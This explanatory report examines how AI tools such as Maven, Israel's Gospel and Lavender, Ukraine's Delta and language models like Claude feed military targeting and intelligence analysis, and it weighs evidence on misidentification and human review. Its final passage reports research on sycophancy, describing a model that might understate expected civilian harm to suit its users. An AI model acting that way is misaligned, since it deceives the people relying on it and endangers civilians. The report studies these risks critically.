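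No published account shows that the software labelled the van as hostile or that the commander trusted it too much, so calling the case an AI error, as people sometimes do, goes further than the evidence. NPR's stories about the official assessment do not mention Maven, and the evidence for its part in the raid comes from Manson's reporting. The software apparently drew attention to a vehicle when everyone expected fighters. Without that alert, the van might have driven up to the soldiers unnoticed, which would have been harmless if Barakat is right and possibly fatal for the soldiers if the military is right. An alert can also give soldiers time for a better warning, but that night most of the available seconds passed before anyone gave one.

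### Kabul, August 2021

The drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a useful comparison because, according to Kraus, the military had no help from Maven. It also had far more time than at Barisha, as a strike team watched Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid group, drive around the city for about eight hours.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence had warned that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla, and Ahmadi was driving one, as many people in Kabul did. The US Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike that autumn and found that the team had interpreted what it saw in light of that warning. When the people on the video exchanged a computer bag, the team suspected it held explosives, but it was probably just a computer bag.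 The containers that Ahmadi and his colleagues loaded into the car held water for his family.

Said found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new evidence to an existing belief. The team was sure it had the right car, and each hour of watching gave it more innocent details to misread. As at Barisha, the military at first said a secondary explosion indicated that the vehicle had carried explosives, and later admitted that it was wrong.

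One member of the Maven team argued on LinkedIn that the ten people would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is partly plausible. Said's review found that a child was visible at the site two minutes before the launch, but only to a viewer who was looking for one, and software is good at detecting people whom viewers might miss. *Point, click, destroy* describes another planned strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven, tested later on the same footage, detected him in less than a second. If software had drawn a box around the child, it might have stopped the strike that killed the ten people.

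But the team's first mistake was believing that Ahmadi was a bomber. Software that detects people and vehicles would have correctly marked a white Corolla and several men, and a person already looking for a bomber could have taken each mark as further evidence for that belief. Software could have helped only by supplying facts from outside the video, such as the address of the aid group's office.

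The Kabul strike also suggests that removing the software isn't enough to restore good judgment. People misread the scene there over eight hours without a software alert, and at Barisha in about a minute with one. Two cases can't establish how often either kind of error happens, and the military investigates few strikes as thoroughly as it did the one in Kabul.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

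In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps began using the Maven Smart System for targeting. The first test, that August, "did not go especially well", according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The system then improved enough for the corps to match the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison is now the most widely quoted claim about the system.

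The claim comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), CSET's study of the corps. Later accounts give different dates. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the achievement in 2022, before the Scarlet Dragon exercises that CSIS links it to.

The comparison measures how few people a headquarters may need to move targets through the process as efficiently as a cell that many regard as the best in US military history. Some of the labour saving also improves safety, because people can't mistype coordinates they no longer have to retype. Under the old process, people collected data, sought permission and matched weapons to targets largely by hand. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the CSET study's description of that work as "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors".

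The published comparison leaves out the quality of the targets, with no share of wrong targets for either team and no count of civilians harmed. The newer team got its result in exercises, where no civilians were at risk, while the older one worked in a war. The figure of 20 covers only the cell itself, not the people who labelled the training images, wrote the software and kept the data feeds running. Networks and computers also improved over the 20 years, so Maven was not the only change.

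The 1,980 extra people in the larger staff presumably spent much of their time moving data between systems rather than checking for mistakes. Large staffs have also made terrible errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

The available figures suggest that commanders have wanted to use the time saved for faster decisions more than for longer reviews. A senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The CSET study describes an ultimate goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those equally and nobody checked anyone else's work, each decision would get 72 seconds.

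One officer told Manson that agreeing with the software became a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." A reviewer working at that pace can still reject an obvious error, such as a cloud labelled as a school bus, but has no time to find out who is in a van. Not all of these decisions approve a strike, and analysts may have spent hours on a target before it reaches the officer.

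## Target generation in Gaza and Ukraine, 2021–2025

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used software in Gaza to propose buildings to bomb and, according to Israeli intelligence officers, to rate residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. An analyst who doubted one of Maven's boxes could check it against the drone video, but membership of a group is harder to check because it isn't visible in a picture. The reviewer has to judge an inference about somebody's role, so most mistakes at this stage are misreadings of context.

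Much of what outsiders know about this software comes from two investigations by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, and *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. All of them spoke anonymously. The investigations describe three tools that do different jobs and fail in different ways.

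### The Gospel proposes buildings

In its four major Gaza operations between 2008 and 2021, Israel attacked roughly 100 to 190 targets a day. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that at this pace, the air force ran out of targets of military value in 2014 and 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

At first, the need for approval limited the number of targets. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army hadn't approved that many. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells the exchange from an account in Yedioth Ahronoth. The air force was then working through a database of targets that analysts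 had compiled over many years. When that ran low, according to the NZ Herald, the IDF turned to the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which could quickly generate hundreds more.

The Gospel processes far more surveillance data than people could read and recommends sites to attack. Its recommendations include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in Gaza. They go to intelligence staff, many of whom work in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the division's "machine" produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year.

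Someone then looks over each target before the attack, although a former intelligence officer said this person "need not spend a lot of time" on it. The target file gives the number of civilians an attack would probably kill, and commanders set a general limit on this number. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target whose file showed five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

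A building is easy to misread because it can have several uses at once. One former intelligence official told +972 that Hamas has something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do it. If the Gospel correctly links one floor of a tower to Hamas, a reviewer who checks only that link will confirm it without learning about the families on the other floors.

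Some of these cases may not have been misreadings. The IDF classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier operations said the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. If so, the reviewers understood what the buildings were. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

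### Lavender rates people

Lavender reportedly scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers choose the score above which the army treats a person as a possible target. In a September 2024 question-and-answer document, Human Rights Watch inferred how such a tool probably works from a book and a presentation by Israeli officers. In the February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

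The method is called positive unlabeled learning. The developers start with a list of people whom the army already considers militants. Nobody else has a label, so the rest of the population is a mixture of civilians and militants whom the army hasn't found. The software looks for characteristics that people on the list share, and then searches for others who have them. In the standard mathematics of the method, what it can learn about a person with characteristics x is

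P(on the list | x) = P(militant | x) × P(on the list | militant, x)

The army wants to know P(militant | x), the probability that a person with characteristics x is a militant. The developers can calculate it only if they know how likely a militant with those characteristics is to be on the list. The usual shortcut is to assume that this likelihood is the same for every militant. That is unlikely to be true, because an intelligence service finds some militants much more easily than others, perhaps because they make a lot of calls or have well-known relatives. The score then partly measures how closely someone resembles the people Israeli intelligence tends to notice.

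The characteristics themselves can mislead. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, gave examples of such characteristics, including belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. It isn't certain that Lavender uses these characteristics. If it does, the war would have made civilians look more suspicious by forcing them to change addresses. By late November 2023, the UN counted 1.7 million people displaced within Gaza.

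Lavender was also likely to mistake civil servants for militants. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a rescue worker or a clerk could have had many of the same contacts as a fighter for ordinary reasons. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender's training data included data on civil defence workers. If the training list counted these workers as militants, the software would have learned to flag other rescuers, and a reviewer who compared a new rescuer's profile with the list would have seen a good match.

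The score and name went to an intelligence officer. In the early weeks, Abraham reports, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without studying the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. This check would catch the mistake if a fighter had given his phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother.

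### "Where's Daddy?" reports that someone is home

The third tool tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an operator when one of these people enters a chosen place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but confirmed no other technical details. An estimate of civilian harm follows, and then a strike. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families there, because they were easiest to find there.

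The alert is about a phone, though, and Human Rights Watch points out that people may swap numbers or devices in an emergency, and that neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough by itself for a precision attack. One of +972's sources described strikes based on a "wide cellular pinpointing" of the target, which saved the work of finding the exact location. Even a correct alert is out of date once the target leaves again.

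On 10 October 2023 an Israeli strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. No public evidence connects this strike to "Where's Daddy?". Such a tool should prevent this kind of mistake when it works, but could cause it when someone other than the target is carrying the phone. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary film of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that in many cases the target turned out to be somewhere else.

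The army used a fourth tool, also based on phone data, to judge whether civilians had left an area. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used the locations of more than a million phones to show on a colour-coded map how many of each block's residents had left. But Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and blockaded its fuel, and bombing had wrecked much of the phone network. A family whose phones had run out of power would have disappeared from the map. This can lead to an omission error, because an officer who sees a block marked empty gets no warning that people are still in it.

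In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had apparently published by accident in the source code of its evacuation website. The data included population figures for each block that were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the IDF used the data for. If planners used these figures to estimate civilian harm, some of their estimates would have counted people who had moved or died years earlier.

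### The reported figures and the IDF's denial

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew from an internal check that about 10% of Lavender's results were wrong. They also described fixed limits on the number of civilian deaths a commander could accept. The limits were allegedly 15 to 20 for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander, according to Noah Sylvia's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

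The IDF rejected most of this in a written response to The Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether someone is one. It described what journalists call Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Commanders must also assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, rather than apply a general allowance to a whole category. The IDF rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

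The broadest part of this denial is hard to believe, because a senior officer in Unit 8200 had told an audience a year earlier about machine learning for finding new terrorists in Gaza. The narrower part could well be true. The IDF was describing what its directives require, while Abraham's sources were describing what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. An army can require analysts to check each target independently and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on the check. The IDF published no review times, rejection rates or examples of targets that analysts turned down, any of which would have helped its case.

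Critics fairly point out that the 20-second figure covers only part of the review before a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that, by Abraham's own account, a strike still had to pass a collateral-damage check after an officer approved the target. An early RUSI commentary said that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. But in a later commentary, Sylvia thinks it unlikely that a lawyer rigorously examined every strike, and suggests that legal advice may have amounted to ticking "yes" or "no" against an acceptable number of deaths.

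So people probably spent much more than 20 seconds on each strike in total. But in the later steps, an officer estimates civilian harm by counting the people around the target, and a lawyer compares that number with the target's value. Neither necessarily rechecks whether the man is a fighter. If only the 20-second check covered that, a wrong identification could pass through every later stage without being reviewed again.

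The documentary adds more witnesses. Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 soldiers for it, but say they had already published some of the testimony in news reports. The film therefore can't count as independent confirmation of Abraham's earlier articles. In the table, the strength of each claim depends on who made it and whether anyone independent of that source has confirmed it.

| Claim | Who makes it | Strength |
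|---|---|---|
| The Gospel helps produce targets much faster | The IDF's spokesperson and a former chief of staff, on the record | Well established |
| The IDF has software that rates people in Gaza | A Unit 8200 officer, in a presentation that Human Rights Watch analysed | Strong, despite the IDF's denial |
| "Where's Daddy?" alerts operators when a marked person arrives | Anonymous officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed the function | Strong for the function, weak for the details |
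| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Anonymous officers, through Abraham | Plausible, but no public document supports it |
| About 10% of the marks were wrong | Anonymous officers, through Abraham | Weak, because the IDF has not published the check |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer, through Abraham | Good evidence that it happened, weak as an average |
| Commanders set fixed limits on civilian deaths | Anonymous officers in both investigations; RUSI finds it increasingly likely | Moderate; the IDF says it assesses each strike separately |

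### What 37,000, 10% and 20 seconds would mean

If the reported figures held across the whole list, N is 37,000 and e is 10%, and the number of wrong marks that survive review is

W = 37,000 × 0.10 × (1 − c) = 3,700 × (1 − c)

Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. The number who stayed on the list depends on the catch rate c, which nobody has published. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male can catch only the women who were wrongly marked. If, hypothetically, women made up 5% of the wrong marks and the reviewer caught them all, c would be 5% and 3,515 people would remain on the list.

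Lavender marked 37,000 men, while the IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, including tunnels, rocket launchers and headquarters as well as homes. At least 1,329 of these were power targets. Even if each of the other 13,671 had been one man from Lavender's list, more than 23,000 men on the list would not have come under attack in that period. The sources don't give the number of wrongly marked people whom Israel killed, and these figures aren't enough to calculate it.

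The 10% error rate is less reliable than it appears, because an internal check can only compare Lavender's marks with what analysts believe about the same people. If the analysts used the same call records, or also counted civil defence workers as militants, they would have agreed with many of the software's mistakes. The rate also depends on the score that officers chose as the threshold, so a check of high scorers would reveal little about people with lower scores. For example, if the 10,000 highest-scoring people included 500 errors (5%), and officers lowered the threshold until the list reached 37,000 people with 10% errors overall, the 27,000 added names would contain 3,200 errors, or about 12%.

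The figures are also hard to reconcile with Israel's own estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was right about 90% of them, it found 33,300 real militants. That would be nearly every member of Hamas and Islamic Jihad combined, unless Islamic Jihad was very large, and an extraordinary result for software working from phone and surveillance data. More likely, Israel's estimate was too low, "militant" included many people who did not fight, or the true error rate was higher than 10%.

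At 20 seconds each, one officer would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to review all 37,000 names. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, which 100 people could complete in 23 working days. The Targets Administrative Division had hundreds of people, though they had other work, and half an hour with the same records would not have corrected a bad training list. Still, if reviews really took 20 seconds, the length of the list doesn't fully explain why. One member of the division told +972 Magazine that the staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

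According to RUSI, Abraham's sources said that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, the army would not learn whom it had killed, its developers would have no corrections to put back into the software, and its commanders could not know how often human approval caught mistakes.

### Misidentification, harm limits and the number of strikes

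Misidentification causes only some of the civilian deaths in a campaign like this. An officer can correctly identify a junior fighter, know that he is at home, and kill his wife and children along with him. The number of people killed this way depends largely on how many civilian deaths the army allows per strike and how many targets it attacks. An invented example shows how much each matters. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, 100 of them aimed at men who are not fighters, and each strike kills the man and five civilians around him.

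| Situation | Strikes | Men wrongly identified | Other civilians killed per strike | Total civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 5,100 |
| Review catches every wrong identification | 900 | 0 | 5 | 4,500 |
| Half as many strikes | 500 | 50 | 5 | 2,550 |
| Stricter limit on civilian harm | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1,100 |

Perfect review prevents 600 deaths here, but the other 88% still occur. With a stricter limit, the army could attack the same men at other times or with smaller weapons and kill far fewer people, even if it identified targets no more accurately.

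The casualty figures suggest that something similar happened in Gaza. By the ceasefire of 23 November 2023, the authorities there had counted 14,800 dead, about 10,000 of them women and children. +972 Magazine reports that the IDF estimated it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Even at the higher number, about four in five of the dead were not militants. A 10% error rate in identifying targets could not by itself produce that ratio, even allowing for the fighters who lay uncounted under rubble and in tunnels and the people who died in attacks that had nothing to do with Lavender.

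Strikes on family homes also killed mainly civilians before these tools existed in their present form. After the 2014 war, the Associated Press found that about 89% of the people killed in such strikes were unarmed residents. The scale grew in 2023. By 11 November, the UN had counted at least 312 families in Gaza that had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in 2014. A former official told +972 that the army had not routinely marked the homes of junior Hamas members in the past, and that a file showing five expected civilian deaths would not always be approved unless a senior commander lived there. Commanders relaxed those rules, and faster software gave them many more homes to consider under the new ones.

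Defenders of the software say it can reduce these deaths. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, told The Media Line, in the article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that AI can model a target's surroundings and show, for example, that a strike from one side would endanger a neighbouring building while a strike from the other would face open ground. This is a real benefit, and RUSI sees no reason to doubt the accuracy of Israel's estimates of civilian harm. But how much an accurate estimate protects civilians depends on how many deaths are allowed, so a strike correctly expected to kill 15 civilians still goes ahead if the limit is 20.

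Some officers in the film describe approving strikes after reading the scene correctly. One told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes another who speaks of "mass killing on an industrial scale". The Jerusalem Post replies that calculating civilian harm does not prove an intention to cause it. That is correct, and the IDF says the calculation exists to prevent excessive harm. But if the first officer's account is true, he had good information and the authority to refuse, and he approved the strikes anyway, so a better warning would not have told him anything he didn't already know.

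Outside assessments divide the blame between the tools and their users. Human Rights Watch concludes that the tools rely on faulty data and crude approximations and may be increasing the danger to civilians, although it could not document when or where the IDF used them. The German outlet netzpolitik.org interviews Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026) about an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Sylvia thinks that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting instead of refining it, and that only people are to blame for failures of accuracy or discrimination. Ben Daniel, who thinks that precision encourages armies to use more force, argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, their signatures are very little evidence of who is being killed.

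Sylvia's view fits the evidence best. Commanders chose the threshold, the civilian-harm limits and the time for review, and they could have chosen differently with the same software. But the tool is at fault when nobody can explain its score, because that makes a hurried review much harder to do well.

### Front-line targets in Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known targeting software mostly handles targets that someone has already found. Delta is a shared digital map on which Ukrainian units combine drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and reports from troops and civilians. Kropyva is a tablet app that shows positions near the front and calculates how a gun crew should aim. GIS Arta takes a target's coordinates and proposes which nearby gun or mortar should fire. Press accounts in 2022 credited it with cutting the time from finding a target to firing from around 20 minutes to about one.

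Kropyva and GIS Arta have little opportunity to misread context because they don't identify targets. If a scout reports a tank, Kropyva calculates the aim and GIS Arta picks the gun. A wrong digit in the coordinates could still kill civilians, but only the scout can misinterpret the object. Delta is more prone to such mistakes because it stores conclusions that other people reached, sometimes hours or days earlier, and because Ukraine has added software that recognises military vehicles in drone video.

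Targets in Ukraine are probably harder to misread than a house in Gaza. A tank is recognizably military, and a soldier in a trench can be identified as a combatant without checking his phone contacts. Many civilians have left the villages closest to the fighting. A drone often stays above the target while the guns fire, so its crew can see what is there even if the map shows something different. This is close to the independent information that a reviewer needs. But a drone above an apartment block at night can't show who is asleep inside, or whether the man with the phone is the man on the list.

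This advantage shrinks quickly away from the trenches. Soldiers on both sides drive ordinary cars and pickups, and some older people have refused to leave villages under fire. Both armies have put troops in schools. If a unit marks a school on Delta because soldiers are sleeping there, the mark remains after they leave until someone removes it. A civilian's report could be mistaken or malicious. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but one minute is little time to notice either, even when he is in plain view.

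There are no public counts of wrong targets for Delta, Kropyva or GIS Arta, so nobody can compare how often their users catch mistakes with how often the IDF does. If Ukrainian gunners do misread context less often, the most likely reason is that most of their targets are openly military and a drone is watching them. Fewer misreadings would not show that they approve targets more carefully. A gun crew that receives coordinates through GIS Arta usually can't see the target and has to trust whoever identified it.

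## Language models in intelligence analysis, 2024–2026

Much like that gun crew, a commander who reads an intelligence report sees only the conclusions that others have drawn from the sources. Since about 2024, a language model may have written some of those conclusions. A language model is software that has learned from vast amounts of text to write answers to questions.

A box on a drone video or a score like Lavender's is clearly a machine's output, but a language model's written assessment looks like a colleague's work. The sentence "The militia stores rockets in the compound" reads the same whether its author visited last week or a model combined an old report with a rumour. Language models also give fluent reasons for their advice, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that these reasons make the advice more credible than the output of older automation.

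### From the files to the briefing

Suppose a commander asks whether a militia is using a walled compound outside a town. The files hold five relevant documents, all invented for this example:

- In 2019 an informant saw rockets there.
- In 2024 an analyst wrote that trucks still visited and storage might be continuing, but gave this judgment low confidence.
- Last month a militia officer mentioned "the depot" in an intercepted call, without saying where it was.
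- Also last month, an aid agency announced that it was handing out flour at the Haddad yard, which is the same compound under its owner's name.
- A satellite image from this week shows trucks at the gate.

| Step | What the software produces | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Every document except the aid agency's notice | The conflicting report |
| Summary | "An informant saw rockets in the compound. Trucks still visit, which suggests continued storage." | The year 2019 and the analyst's low confidence |
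| Assessment | "The militia is resupplying its depot by truck." | The difference between what the image shows (trucks) and what the model inferred (whose they are and what they carry) |
| Briefing | "Active rocket depot, resupplied this week." | Any sign of doubt |

Retrieval software picks the stored passages closest in meaning to the question, which often works better than matching keywords. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested a German tool called deepCOM, whose search could match two spellings of a Syrian airfield's name. But the aid agency's notice mentions neither rockets nor a militia and uses another name altogether, so it may rank too low to reach the model.

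The summary loses details because it has to be short. deepCOM reduces each paragraph to one sentence, mainly by cutting parts of sentences, and a phrase like "with low confidence" is easy to cut. With other settings, the model added too much from its training data. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which models summarising medical evidence sometimes overstated the results and sometimes made them vaguer.

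A commander who checks the briefing's citation will find a real report of rockets in that compound, but the compound may now hold only flour.

NATO's intelligence doctrine guards against part of this problem by separating probability from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 60 to 90%, while "low confidence" means that the evidence is fragmentary or comes from a doubtful source. A briefing that gives the probability but omits the confidence makes a guess look like a finding. Dover, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, wants analysts to also state how confident they are in the prompt, the model and its output.

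Small losses add up over several steps. If each of the four steps preserves a given caveat 90% of the time, the caveat reaches the commander about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the report has four caveats and the software loses them independently, all four arrive about 19% of the time.

Human staff also drop dates and caveats when they shorten a file, but a commander can ask the analyst who wrote a summary what it left out. A model asked the same question writes a new answer, which may not reflect how it produced the summary.

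### What officials have confirmed

US intelligence agencies acknowledge circulating machine-made products. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, described a label that reads "machine-generated GEOINT". According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product, and Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this. He did not mention language models. Such a label warns readers that no analyst has checked the product, but it doesn't help them find an outdated source.

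In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments, which are a report's main conclusions, and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with its role in drafting key judgments, because an analyst who receives a drafted judgment starts from the AI's answer.

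The best-known military case is Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude extensively for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic was then refusing to drop contract terms barring mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon soon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

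Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both, though neither remark was about accuracy.

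### What anonymous sources add

The more specific claims about Claude and targeting come from anonymous sources. Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post, in a report partly reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritise targets in Iran. Two of them said that most parts of the military used the combination daily. According to The Decoder, the Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them. But "the system" includes Maven's other software, so this doesn't establish that Claude chose or ranked any targets.

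Jeans and Stone of Reuters cite two people who said that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), citing an anonymous senior official, reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael has discussed the aftermath on the record, and Fortune (2026) quotes his fear that the software might fail or refuse in "the next fight like this one". His comment suggests that forces were relying on the software but doesn't specify what they used it for.

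Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes that Claude picks targets. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets. It describes Claude as an add-on because Maven could combine data and assess strike damage before language models existed.

This account is compatible with most of what the anonymous sources said. Other models could find and rank the targets while Claude retrieved files and answered questions about them. Claude would still have plenty of influence over the decision, since in the invented example the aid agency's notice is lost during retrieval, before anyone recommends anything.

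Claude's presence in Maven is well established, while the claim that it helps prioritise targets is plausible but rests on anonymous accounts. Nobody has published a prompt, an answer or a target file that shows how far a commander relied on Claude's wording. Moving to other models also makes reviewers' work harder, because an analyst who has learned where one model tends to go wrong has to start again with the next. This applies even if the swap itself is simple, as a source close to Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

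### Studies of people working with model-written text

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given working intelligence analysts model-written assessments that contained known errors, so how often analysts catch such errors is unknown. The closest evidence is the experiment by Nitzl and colleagues with 29 German soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence.

The soldiers received 50 news articles on the 2017 sarin attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, about a third of which were directly useful. Fourteen soldiers had deepCOM's AI search, summaries and highlighting of names and places. The other 15 used the same interface with a keyword search. Each soldier had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing at least one source per answer, and another five minutes to rate how likely various statements were. Seven experienced analysts did the task without AI or a time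 limit, and their answers served as the benchmark.

The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for those without it, and their probability ratings were closer to the experts'. Most of the gain came from questions with short factual answers, such as what weapons the US used in its retaliatory strike. Misread context is least likely to be the problem on such questions. On questions that called for an argument about less clear evidence, the AI group scored slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

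Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took almost four hours and the soldiers took 30 minutes. This comparison is weak because 30 minutes was the cutoff for all the soldiers, including those without AI, and neither group of soldiers matched the experts. The experiment doesn't measure deference to a wrong assessment, because the soldiers wrote their own answers and nobody planted errors in the summaries.

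Studies that did recruit people with intelligence experience addressed different questions. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts, who made 2,544 judgments about whether images were real or AI-generated. Training helped, but this is a different skill from noticing that a date has been left out of a paragraph. *SmartBook* (2023), a project on machine-drafted situation reports, recruited ten military personnel with experience writing intelligence reports, too few to estimate how often analysts miss an error.

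Evidence on explanations comes from experiments outside intelligence work. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People who saw an explanation were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Explanations had no significant effect on how long people took or how often they clicked on sources. If commanders react the same way, explanations will make them more likely to approve a wrong assessment.

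A model's stated certainty may have a similar effect. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people. Working alone, they were right about 62% of the time and rated their confidence at about 66%, once the researchers had excluded the least confident. Their confidence rose substantially when they saw a model's answers along with its confidence. The German soldiers with AI were no more confident than those without it, perhaps because everyone knew they had run out of time to read the sources.

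Citations help only if they are correct and someone opens them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of published research, mentions a system whose citations were 96% accurate. At that rate, if errors are independent, there is about a 36% chance that all the citations in a 25-citation report are correct. The review found no system that fully met the standard of verified intelligence, which requires traceable claims, well-judged confidence and disclosure of disagreements between sources. The papers it covers tested earlier models, so current models may come closer.

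### The case against general-purpose models

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They worry about cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. An analyst who stops comparing sources may gradually lose the ability to do so, as Patriot officers lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

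They also list faults that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models, though not in military operations. One is sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. A model might understate expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

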